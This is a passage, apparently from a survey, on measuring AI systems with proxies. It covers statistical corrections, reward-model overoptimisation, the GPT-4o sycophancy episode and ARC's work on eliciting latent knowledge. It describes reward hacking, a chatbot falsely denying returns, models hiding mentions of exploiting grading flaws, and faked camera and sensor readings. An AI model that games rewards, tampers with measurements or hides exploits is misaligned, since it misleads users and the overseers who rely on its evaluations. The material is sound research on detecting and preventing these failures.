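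These guarantees hold only if the labelled cases are representative of the unlabelled ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that PPI fails when a case's chance of being labelled depends on its unseen outcome.

### When a correction increases error

The correction adds noise of its own, because the developer estimates the bias from a limited number of labels. Darmon and colleagues prove that PPI reduces the mean squared error only if the size of the proxy's bias is greater than

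σ_d / √n

In the example, this threshold is 0.20/√500 = 0.009, so correcting a bias of 0.03 is worthwhile. If the true bias were only 0.005, the typical error would be 0.006 without the correction and 0.009 with it. With 50 audits instead of 500, the threshold would be 0.028.

This rule is hard to apply near the threshold, because σ_d/√n is also the standard error of the estimated bias. A developer who finds no significant bias may have too few labels to detect it. Skipping the correction also gives up an interval that allows for the bias, so it makes most sense when other evidence suggests that the proxy is accurate.

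A later version of the method, PPI++, uses the labels to decide how much weight to give the proxy. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that PPI++ is guaranteed to improve on the labels alone only in large samples, and not always, as its developers wrote, because the weight is itself an estimate. For normally distributed data, it improves on them only if the correlation between proxy and outcome exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.2 for 27 labels and 0.1 for 102, so a model developer with few labels and a weak proxy does better to ignore the proxy.

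### Two uses in which every candidate failed

Darmon and colleagues describe six uses of the framework at Meta. Four ended with an accepted proxy and the other two with every candidate rejected. They altered the published figures for confidentiality but state that the relative sizes and the conclusions are unchanged.

One rejection arose in estimating the share of scam accounts on a messaging platform. Experts had labelled about 42,000 of the more than one million accounts, but they drew these from a review queue that greatly overrepresented flagged content. The candidate proxies were a larger-scale form of human review (proxy A) and two classifiers based on language models.

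| Method | Estimated share of scams |
|---|---|
| Expert labels, unweighted | 31.9% |
| Expert labels, weighted to match the population | 3.0% |
| Proxy A alone | 13.9% |
| Proxy A corrected with PPI | 10.7% |

Proxy A closely matched the experts' judgments in the unweighted sample. After weighting, it detected only 17.3% of scam accounts, and the two classifiers detected 31.6% and 30.1%. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) brought proxy A's estimate closer to the weighted estimate of 3.0%, but it was still about 3.5 times as high because the correction came from a sample that did not represent the population. The weighted estimate is also uncertain because the effective sample size was too low. The team rejected all three candidates and turned to combining several proxies.

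The other rejection is the only one of the six uses where the proxy was meant to train a model. A team working on ad quality wanted to personalise ads, which required an outcome for each user. Because anonymisation made the quality signal unavailable for individuals, the team looked for a proxy. No proxy passed, and Meta did not go ahead with a personalisation model trained on biased outcomes.

### New domains

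At the fourth level, the developer plots the outcome's estimate against the proxy's for many past domains and fits a line. In a good result, the points lie close to the line and its slope is near one. The I² statistic is the share of the variation around the line that sampling error does not explain. A high value means the relationship differs between domains and may not hold in the next one. Darmon and colleagues consider these checks unreliable with fewer than five domains.

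Meta had a model that immediately predicted revenue minus what customers fail to pay, an outcome that takes more than 60 days to mature. In 22 past experiments with 27 test versions, the model was too noisy to predict individual outcomes well, but it did better on treatment effects. Its estimates explained 82% of the variation in the actual effects, with a slope of 0.98, and had the same sign as the actual effects in 23 of the 27 comparisons. I², the estimated share of variation across comparisons that is not due to chance, was about zero.

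However, predictions of effects left out of the fit were poor, missing by 0.84 on average, about twice the median standard error of 0.41. The team therefore uses the proxy to decide whether an effect is positive and waits for the real outcome when it needs the exact size. The proxy now supports about 300 experiments a year.

The evidence for using the sign is good but limited. With 27 comparisons, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 67% to 94%. The individual effects are also so noisy that an I² of zero is weak evidence of stability.

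If the fitted line has the wrong slope or height, the developer can use it to convert proxy estimates into outcome estimates. If the bias also varies between domains, the interval has to be wider. Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, subtract the average past bias and use a margin of

1.96 × √(σ² + γ²)

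where σ is the standard error of the new proxy estimate and γ is the standard deviation of the bias across past domains. Suppose the chatbot company expands to a new country, where the proxy again averages 0.12 over 10,000 chats. In earlier countries its bias averaged 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The estimate is 0.09, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.13. More unaudited chats would hardly narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty is about the bias.

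Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues tested this on a model that estimated the share of toxic comments at 25 online publications, treating each publication in turn as new. The proxy's 95% interval overlapped the interval from human labels 64% of the time without the adjustment and 96% with it. The adjustment also increased the proxy interval's average width from half that of the human-label interval to 1.3 times. Overlap is an easy test to pass, because two intervals can overlap even if one misses the true value. The method also relies on the proxy's bias in the new domain being similar to its bias in earlier ones.

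Changing the model being evaluated can also change the domain. Many developers use a language model to judge other models' answers and correct its verdicts with the earlier formula for false positives and false negatives. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examines what happens when developers measure the judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another model.

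Suppose model A is right 70% of the time and model B 65%. The judge grades 60% of A's answers correctly and 75% of B's, with equal error rates for right and wrong answers, so it passes 54% of A's answers and 57.5% of B's. If the developer corrects both figures with the error rates measured on A, the estimates are 70% for A and 87.5% for B. This correction increases B's false lead from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points. Using B's own error rates would give the correct estimate for B, 65%.

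Fiedler found that a judge's accuracy can depend heavily on which model wrote the answers. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions, one judge scored 0.18 on answers by Gemma 3 and 0.53 on answers by Qwen 2.5, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score is the judge's accuracy on right answers plus its accuracy on wrong answers, minus 1. Applying the same correction for judge errors to both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Developers who compare models should therefore collect some human labels for each one.

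### When nobody observes the target

All four levels need a trusted measurement of the target. Without one, a developer can still check whether a model has learned to predict something it should not. Coston (2026) proposes a statistical test for this in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. Discriminant validity is a term from psychology, meaning that a measure does not capture things it is not supposed to.

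The developer first lists one or more permissible outcomes, which are reasonable proxies for the target, and one impermissible outcome. For a law school that wants to admit students who will do well, grades and passing the bar exam are permissible, while race and gender are impermissible. For a model of medical need, the impermissible outcome might be spending, the faulty label in the health-cost study.

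The next step is to test whether the model's score predicts the permissible outcomes better than the impermissible one. Coston first uses Platt scaling, fitted on cases set aside for this purpose, to convert the score into a separate probability for each outcome. Each probability is the best forecast of its outcome that a Platt scaling curve can produce from the score. The developer then calculates the loss on each outcome for each person. If there is only one permissible outcome, a significance test compares its losses with those on the impermissible outcome. If there are several, the test ranks each person's losses and checks whether the impermissible outcome tends to have the highest loss.

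A positive result, which Coston calls "discriminant", is evidence that the model predicts the permissible outcomes better. The opposite result, "indiscriminant", is inconclusive, because the model may be predicting the wrong thing or there may be too little data to show that it is not.

Coston tried the test on law school data, with a model that used entrance test scores and college grades to predict whether first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and bar passage. The result for gender was positive, since gender was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for only 2.4%. The result for race was inconclusive, with race the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students. The result was also not positive for a second model, which was trained to hide race.

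These results are hard to interpret because 93% of the students in the data were white. A forecaster who knows nothing about individual students can give every student a 93% chance of being white and get an average logarithmic penalty of 0.25. The equivalent forecast for whether a student's grades are above the median is 50%, which gets a penalty of 0.69. A score with no information about students would therefore appear to predict race better than grades, even after calibration. A developer could correct for this by measuring how much the score improves on the constant forecast for each outcome.

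The concern about race is still well founded for the first model. Its AUC, which does not depend on how common an outcome is, was 0.89 for race, 0.76 for bar passage and about 0.65 or less for grades. The scores of the model trained to hide race correlated only 0.10 with race, so the share of white students may explain that model's result.

Coston's second example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts have used to predict reoffending. The permissible outcome was re-arrest within two years, which Coston stresses is a poor measure of crime. The impermissible outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. The test was inconclusive for both. The p-value for age was close to 1, though far fewer defendants were under 25 than were re-arrested, so the same problem arises. The p-value for race was 0.0255, just above the 0.025 threshold Coston used to account for running two tests.

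Even if COMPAS had predicted re-arrest better than it predicted race, that would not have shown that it predicts crime, because such a model can still reproduce the bias in arrests. The test can rule out only one wrong target at a time, and the developer has to think of that target first.

### What validation data cannot show

Validation data provide little evidence about cases unlike those in the sample. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of case that is missing from the sample, and a sample can easily miss rare failures. If one chat in 1,000 contains a serious error but scores highly on the proxy, a random sample of 500 chats has a 61% chance of including no such chat.

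A proxy's errors matter most when the proxy is used to reward a policy, because training can make those errors common. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a robot reward model that passed two standard checks: it was accurate overall, and training on it raised the success rate. But the training also made robots more likely to complete the task with the wrong object.

*CriticHack* explains that a small amount of optimisation makes an outcome more frequent whenever its average reward is above the overall average. Suppose 50% of attempts succeed and score 0.8, 10% use the wrong object and score 0.7, and 40% fail and score 0.2. The overall average is 0.55. The reward model correctly scores success higher than using the wrong object, but both score above 0.55, so both become more common. Stronger optimisation favours the outcomes with the very highest scores. In one task these were attempts with the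 wrong object, and the success rate then fell.

A model that is more accurate on old data can perform worse in practice. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compared five variants of models that learn to imitate demonstrations. Variants with lower error on held-out demonstrations tended to do worse on a real robot, and the one with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. This was partly because the study measured the errors over different lengths of time, but the pattern also appeared in the only two variants that were directly comparable.

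The source of the validation cases matters for reward models. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on examples from the training set was a much better predictor than accuracy on a general benchmark of which reward model would train the better language model.

Even suitable validation cases reflect the policy as it was before training, and training can change a policy quickly. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45 of training, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. A developer who trains a policy on a proxy therefore needs new labels for the trained policy's outputs, including some that the proxy scores highest.

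## How far a proxy can be optimised

Validation data show a proxy's errors in ordinary cases, but when the proxy is used for selection or training, the highest-scoring cases matter most. A case can score highly because it is good or because the proxy overestimates it, and strong optimisation favours both.

### Selection alone

A proxy score can overstate true value even when no model is trained on it. Suppose the shopping chatbot writes 1,000 candidate replies to a customer and sends the one with the highest proxy score. Each score is the reply's true value plus an error. Value and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. On average, the reply sent has a proxy score of about 4.6 but a true value of only about 2.3.

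Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When value and error are independent and normal with means of zero,

expected value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

When the value and the error have equal variances, error makes up half of any score on average. If the error had nine times the variance of the value, the highest-scoring of 1,000 replies would score about 10 but have a true value of about 1.

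The table shows the effect of increasing the number of replies when the variances are equal. The last column is the average value of the best reply in the set, which the company would get if it could measure value directly.

| Replies | Score of the winner | Value of the winner | Value of the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

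The gap between score and value grows, so a company that takes the scores literally will be more and more disappointed. However, the winner's value also keeps rising, so this kind of error makes selection less efficient but never harmful.

Some proxy errors do not make selection less efficient. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates the value of every output by the same amount. This proxy still ranks outputs perfectly, so selecting with it works as well as selecting on the true value. An error causes harm only if it is related to the true value in a way that makes the highest-scoring outputs tend to be worse.

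### Features that the proxy leaves out

Raising a proxy's score can use up something that the proxy ignores. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several features, all of which people want more of. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The proxy rewards only some of the features, and each feature has a lowest possible level.

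They prove that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every feature that the proxy leaves out is at its lowest level there. If one of these features were still above its lowest level, the optimiser could reduce it slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the proxy rewards, so the state would not be final.

One of their examples is a content platform whose value is the sum of four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose no feature can fall below zero, and the platform starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 18. Moving resources towards revenue and engagement raises the total at first, and it can reach 20, with all four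 features at 5. If the optimiser continues until diversity and well-being are at zero, revenue and engagement are 7.1 each and the total falls to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the theorem alone does not show that the final state is bad. Their second theorem adds a condition called compactness, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any one direction will either exhaust the available resources or make things worse than any chosen standard. If this condition holds, and at least one ignored feature can fall far enough, optimising the proxy will eventually push value below that standard.

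Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), objects that ignored features may not be able to fall that far. In Neth's example, there are two features, x and y, such as happiness and beauty, and neither can go below zero. A state is feasible if

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Value is x + y, but the proxy is x alone. Wherever the optimiser starts, maximising the proxy reduces y to zero and raises x to about 4.25, so the final value is also about 4.25. This is worse than the starting value of 6 at (3, 3), but slightly better than the starting value of 4 at (2, 2), where people benefit from the optimisation.

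Stopping early would have been better in both cases. From (2, 2), the optimiser can raise x to 4 before it has to reduce y, which gives a value of 6. In the best feasible state, both features are about 3.32 and the value is 6.64.

Neth also objects that compactness excludes any measure of value with a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we convert x + y to a scale from 0 to 1 that ranks states in the same order. Compactness then fails, even though the optimiser ends in the same state as before and (3, 3) is still better than it.

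Neth proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state with the highest value, at least one ignored feature is above its lowest level. Maximising the proxy then cannot lead to the best state.
- *Actual Balance* holds if some ignored feature is above its lowest level now, and every feasible state with that feature at its lowest level is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than they are.

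Minimal Balance holds in the example from either starting point. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because no state with y at zero has a value above 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2).

Actual Balance is the more useful condition for a developer because it compares the result with doing nothing. It also suggests checking whether any gain in the proxy could make up for the worst possible loss in something the proxy ignores. For example, if no rise in customer satisfaction could make up for the shopping chatbot's claims becoming as inaccurate as possible, the company should not maximise satisfaction without a limit or a separate check on accuracy.

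These results describe where optimisation ends, not how soon value starts to fall. They also assume the optimiser has enough control to get there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can avoid the bad outcome by regularly changing the proxy to cover the features that matter most at the time. Neth replies that this requires measuring those features, and the proxy was used because they were hard to measure. Stopping when value starts to fall is less demanding, because it requires knowing only whether value is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell if effects take months to appear or if something else is changing value at the same time.

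### Measured curves

Researchers had often seen the target get worse as a model improved on its proxy, but measuring this with people is expensive because it takes many judgements. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a "gold standard" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold-standard model.

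They used two methods of optimisation, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks one, as in the selection example.

They measured how far optimisation had moved a model from its starting point using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's outputs. If training raises the frequency of one kind of reply from 1% to 50% and leaves the relative frequencies of all other replies unchanged, the KL divergence is 1.6. Picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of 5.9.

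With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Under the second, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

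Larger reward models had lower values of β, so policies could be optimised further before the gold score fell. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

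The selection example cannot explain the decline in these curves, because value never falls in that example. Gao and colleagues think most of the decline came from outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. A policy can then earn more reward by writing answers far longer than any in that data, even when the extra length no longer helps.

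In these experiments, the gold model stood in for human judgement. The curves are therefore optimistic, because they leave out any gap between what people approve of and what is good for them. That gap was the main problem in the marketplace experiments with hindsight.

### What later work found

The same curve appears when developers do not train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods such as DPO and used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

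Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that, if the true values of responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, no policy can gain more than

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term limits how much a policy can gain by moving a certain distance, even with a perfect proxy. The second limits how much anyone can learn about which responses are good.

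The smaller of K and the logarithm sets the limit. If K is smaller, the developer could gain by optimising further. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise the limit and exposes the policy to more of the proxy's errors. The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. When data are the constraint, going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40%.

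Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score reached at any amount of optimisation. With noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2%, log M without the square root explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained only 57%. The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The experiments reweighted or selected responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

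*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, as well as rise and then fall. A developer therefore cannot assume that early improvement will continue, or that an early decline means the proxy is useless.

A proxy can also be overoptimised without changing a model's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an automated search that rewrote a model's prompt. One change raised the agreement between the model's explanations and the reference explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model had started copying the reference wording and was no more precise at finding defects.

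### Correlated proxies

The curves suggest keeping the policy close to where the proxy is reliable. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises this idea by defining reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as a language model before reinforcement learning or the behaviour of ordinary human drivers. A proxy is "r-correlated" if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

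In one simulation, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true reward depends on everyone's travel time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But a policy trained to maximise average speed learns to block the entrance to a motorway, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars at the entrance never get on. Human drivers almost never do this, so validation data from normal traffic would not reveal the problem.

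Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the true reward improves. Measuring both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. Suppose that r is 0.8 and training has raised the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.5, the true reward has risen by at least 0.33. If χ² is 4, the formula gives −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

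The formula suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The penalty should be stronger when the correlation is weaker. Developers can estimate r from validation data, provided the cases come from the base policy.

This penalty differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways. First, it grows much faster when the new policy does things the base policy almost never does. Raising the frequency of a behaviour from 1% to 50% gives a KL divergence of 1.6 and a χ² of 24. Raising it from 0.01% to 50% gives a KL divergence of 3.9 and a χ² of about 2,500.

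Second, it compares the situations that the two policies reach as well as the actions they choose. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy in its individual actions, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, comparing situations is equivalent to comparing actions.

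The table shows the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better). The third row uses the KL penalty on actions that is standard for language models, and the fourth uses the χ² penalty on situations and actions.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic control | Blood sugar (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
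| Proxy with the KL penalty | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with the χ² penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, every policy did far worse than the one it started from, although every proxy had correlated with the true reward. The χ² penalty helped most with blood sugar, where small changes in action add up. For the chatbot, its advantage over the KL penalty was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

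These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer who cannot observe the true reward would have to guess. The χ² penalty tended to work over a wider range of strengths, so a wrong guess should do less harm. But it is harder to apply when a model takes many steps, because developers have to train a second network to estimate the divergence.

### Errors with heavy tails

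A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. The probability falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, but more slowly in a heavy-tailed one, which makes extreme errors much more common.

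Suppose the starting policy's scores have a heavy tail, with a 1/t³ chance of exceeding t. One output in a million then scores above 100. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time raises its average score by about a point or more, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only 0.08. Rarer outputs allow a similar gain with less divergence. One output in a trillion scores above 10,000, and producing these once in 10,000 replies takes a divergence of only 0.0017. If the scores were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, outputs above 100 would be so rare that producing them 1% of the time would take a divergence of about 50.

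Kwa and colleagues prove that when proxy scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy in KL divergence. If the high scores come from error in the proxy, the true value need not improve, an outcome they call "catastrophic Goodhart". A KL penalty does not rule this out, because the penalty on such a policy is close to zero.

If a proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then the true value of the best policy provably rises without limit as the developer weakens the KL penalty.

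The proxy's errors must be independent of the true value here, and it is not enough for them to be unbiased. In one example, value is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right about responses more than one standard deviation from average. For the mediocre responses in between, its errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, so a developer who checked for bias at every level of value would find none. Yet a score above 6 is more than a million times as likely to come from a mediocre response as from an excellent one. Under strong selection, the average value of the chosen responses falls back to zero, the same as with no selection.

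To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would gain only 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of 13. This suggests that heavy tails were not a problem for those two models, although the search could cover only a tiny part of possible text.

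Gao and colleagues still saw gold scores fall, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and value are dependent in real reward models. The KL penalty alone therefore cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

A developer can avoid the heavy-tailed case by limiting the reward to a fixed range. This works well if the extreme scores are mostly mistakes, but not if the target itself has extreme values that matter. For example, if a trading system's reward is capped at a certain profit or loss, the system receives the same penalty for a loss at the limit as for one ten times larger.

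### User ratings in GPT-4o's reward

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

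Adding users' ratings to a model's reward can make flattery more common, even if the ratings are a useful signal. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings average 0.5 for the honest reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. If ratings make up 20% of the reward and the main signal makes up the rest, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.50. If ratings make up more than about 43%, the flattering reply scores higher, and training favours it.

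OpenAI's offline evaluations before the release looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and appeared to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

The trial with users was a weak check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the reward. A model that had learned to earn ratings by flattering people would score well on both the reward and the trial. The testers' impressions were less precise, but training had not optimised the model to please them.

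The case does not isolate the effect of using user ratings as a reward, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

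### Which signals to train on and which to hold back

A developer with several proxies does not have to train on all of them. Training on a good signal makes a good model more likely, but it also makes the signal a worse test, because a bad model may learn to pass. Bayes' rule shows how to weigh these effects:

odds of a good model after passing = base odds × likelihood ratio

The base odds are the odds that training produces a good model. The likelihood ratio is the chance that a good model passes the test, divided by the chance that a bad one does.

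Suppose a company can train on expert audits of its chatbot's advice or save them for a final check. If it saves them, training is as likely to produce a bad model as a good one. If it trains on them, a good model becomes four times as likely as a bad one, but bad models become much better at passing the audits.

| | Audits held back | Audits used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Base odds of a good model | 1 | 4 |
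| Chance that a good model passes | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Chance that a bad model passes | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Likelihood ratio | 9 | 1.6 |
| Odds of a good model after passing | 9 | 6.3 |
| Average number of training runs for one pass | 2 | 1.1 |

If the company holds the audits back from training, a model that passes them has a 90% chance of being good, compared with 86% if it trains on them. With these likelihood ratios, training on the audits is better only if it raises the share of models that are good before any test above about 85% (odds of about 5.7).

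The answer changes if the company can pay for only one training run and will release the model whether or not it passes the test. The test then has no effect on what the company releases, so only the chance of training a good model matters. That chance is 80% if the company trains on the audits and 50% if it holds them back.

Repeated attempts can also let a bad model pass by chance. If a training method never produces good models, and each bad model has an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one of 20 attempts will pass 88% of the time. Several failures in a row are therefore a reason to doubt the method, and a later pass should not remove that doubt. Developers also make a check less reliable when they repeatedly use it to adjust training, because they are then selecting for models that pass it, even if the model never receives it as a reward.

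Real developers do not know the numbers in the table, but they can ask what a model would learn from each signal. Training on a signal makes most sense when the easiest way to score well is to do the task properly. For example, the easiest way to pass a test of whether a recommended television has the required resolution is to recommend one that does. A signal that mainly reveals bad behaviour, which a model could learn to hide, is more useful for checking the model than for training it. If a model's written reasoning sometimes mentions exploiting a flaw in the grading, for instance, penalising those mentions could teach the model to leave them out and still exploit the flaw.

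The check should also have different errors from the reward. Thumbs-up ratings and a customer survey at the end of the chat would both favour a chatbot that makes false claims convincingly, so holding back the survey as a check would add little. The company could train on simulated hindsight judgements and hold back audits and ratings from a month later. If it has many audits, it can train on some kinds and reserve others. Reserving a random half would be a weaker check because both halves share the auditors' blind spots.

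## Proxies that the model can influence

Suppose the shopping company trains its chatbot to reduce returns. The chatbot can do this by recommending better products or by falsely telling customers that the shop does not accept returns. The false claim lowers the return rate without helping customers. This is tampering, which means changing a measurement without changing what it is meant to measure. A policy can overoptimise a proxy without tampering, for example by finding answers that a reward model misjudges, but tampering also corrupts the evidence a developer would use to notice the problem.

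Forecasts can change outcomes too. If a widely read model predicts a petrol shortage, drivers may fill their tanks and cause one. The record of the shortage is accurate, but the forecast helped cause it. In both cases, the proxy's reliability depends on what the model later says or does.

### Predicting what the camera shows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, such as locking doors and moving machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose footage looks best to them.

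Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera that shows a picture of it. An accurate model would then predict footage of a diamond, and people would approve the sequence. The target is the diamond's location, but the recorded outcome is the camera's picture. Training on more footage would make the model better at predicting the picture, even when it is faked.

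To predict the footage correctly, the model must somehow represent the theft and the screen. So Christiano and colleagues consider adding a "reporter", a second output that uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They call the problem of getting honest answers from the reporter "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. People can supply reliable answers only for simple cases, so the developer has to train the reporter on those and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones.

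Two different reporters would do equally well on the simple cases. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's own representation of the diamond into an answer. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever people are right. If the screen would fool a person, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there. Mistakes in the training labels favor the human simulator, which reproduces them and so gets the lower loss.

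Better labels help only up to a point. A person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera in ways that would fool an onlooker, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulates the onlooker would get these cases wrong. A reporter that simulates a much more careful onlooker, who checks for every trick a person could devise, would get them right but still miss tricks that no person understands.

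ARC rejects a training method if it can describe any plausible case in which the method fails, however unlikely. ARC does this because a method suited to today's systems might stop working soon after systems outsmart people, with little warning. The counterexamples show that a method can fail but don't show how often it would. A developer with a weaker model may reasonably use a method that ARC has rejected, but has to test whether it works.

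### More sensors, later sensors and imaginary ones

One response is to add cameras or put a scale under the diamond. Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they do not want to rely on them. If three sensors each had an independent 10% chance of missing a theft, all three would miss only one theft in 1,000. But a system that searches for plans with good readings on all three sensors will favour any plan that fakes all three readings at once, such as taking over the computer that receives them.

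The developer could keep some sensors out of the predictor's training and show their readings only to the people who label the cases. The labelers would then notice some tampering that the main camera misses. In a later post, the Alignment Research Center replies that the reporter could learn to predict the hidden sensors as well and answer with what a person would conclude from all the readings. This may take little extra computation if the model can see the sensors or guess where the developer tends to put them.

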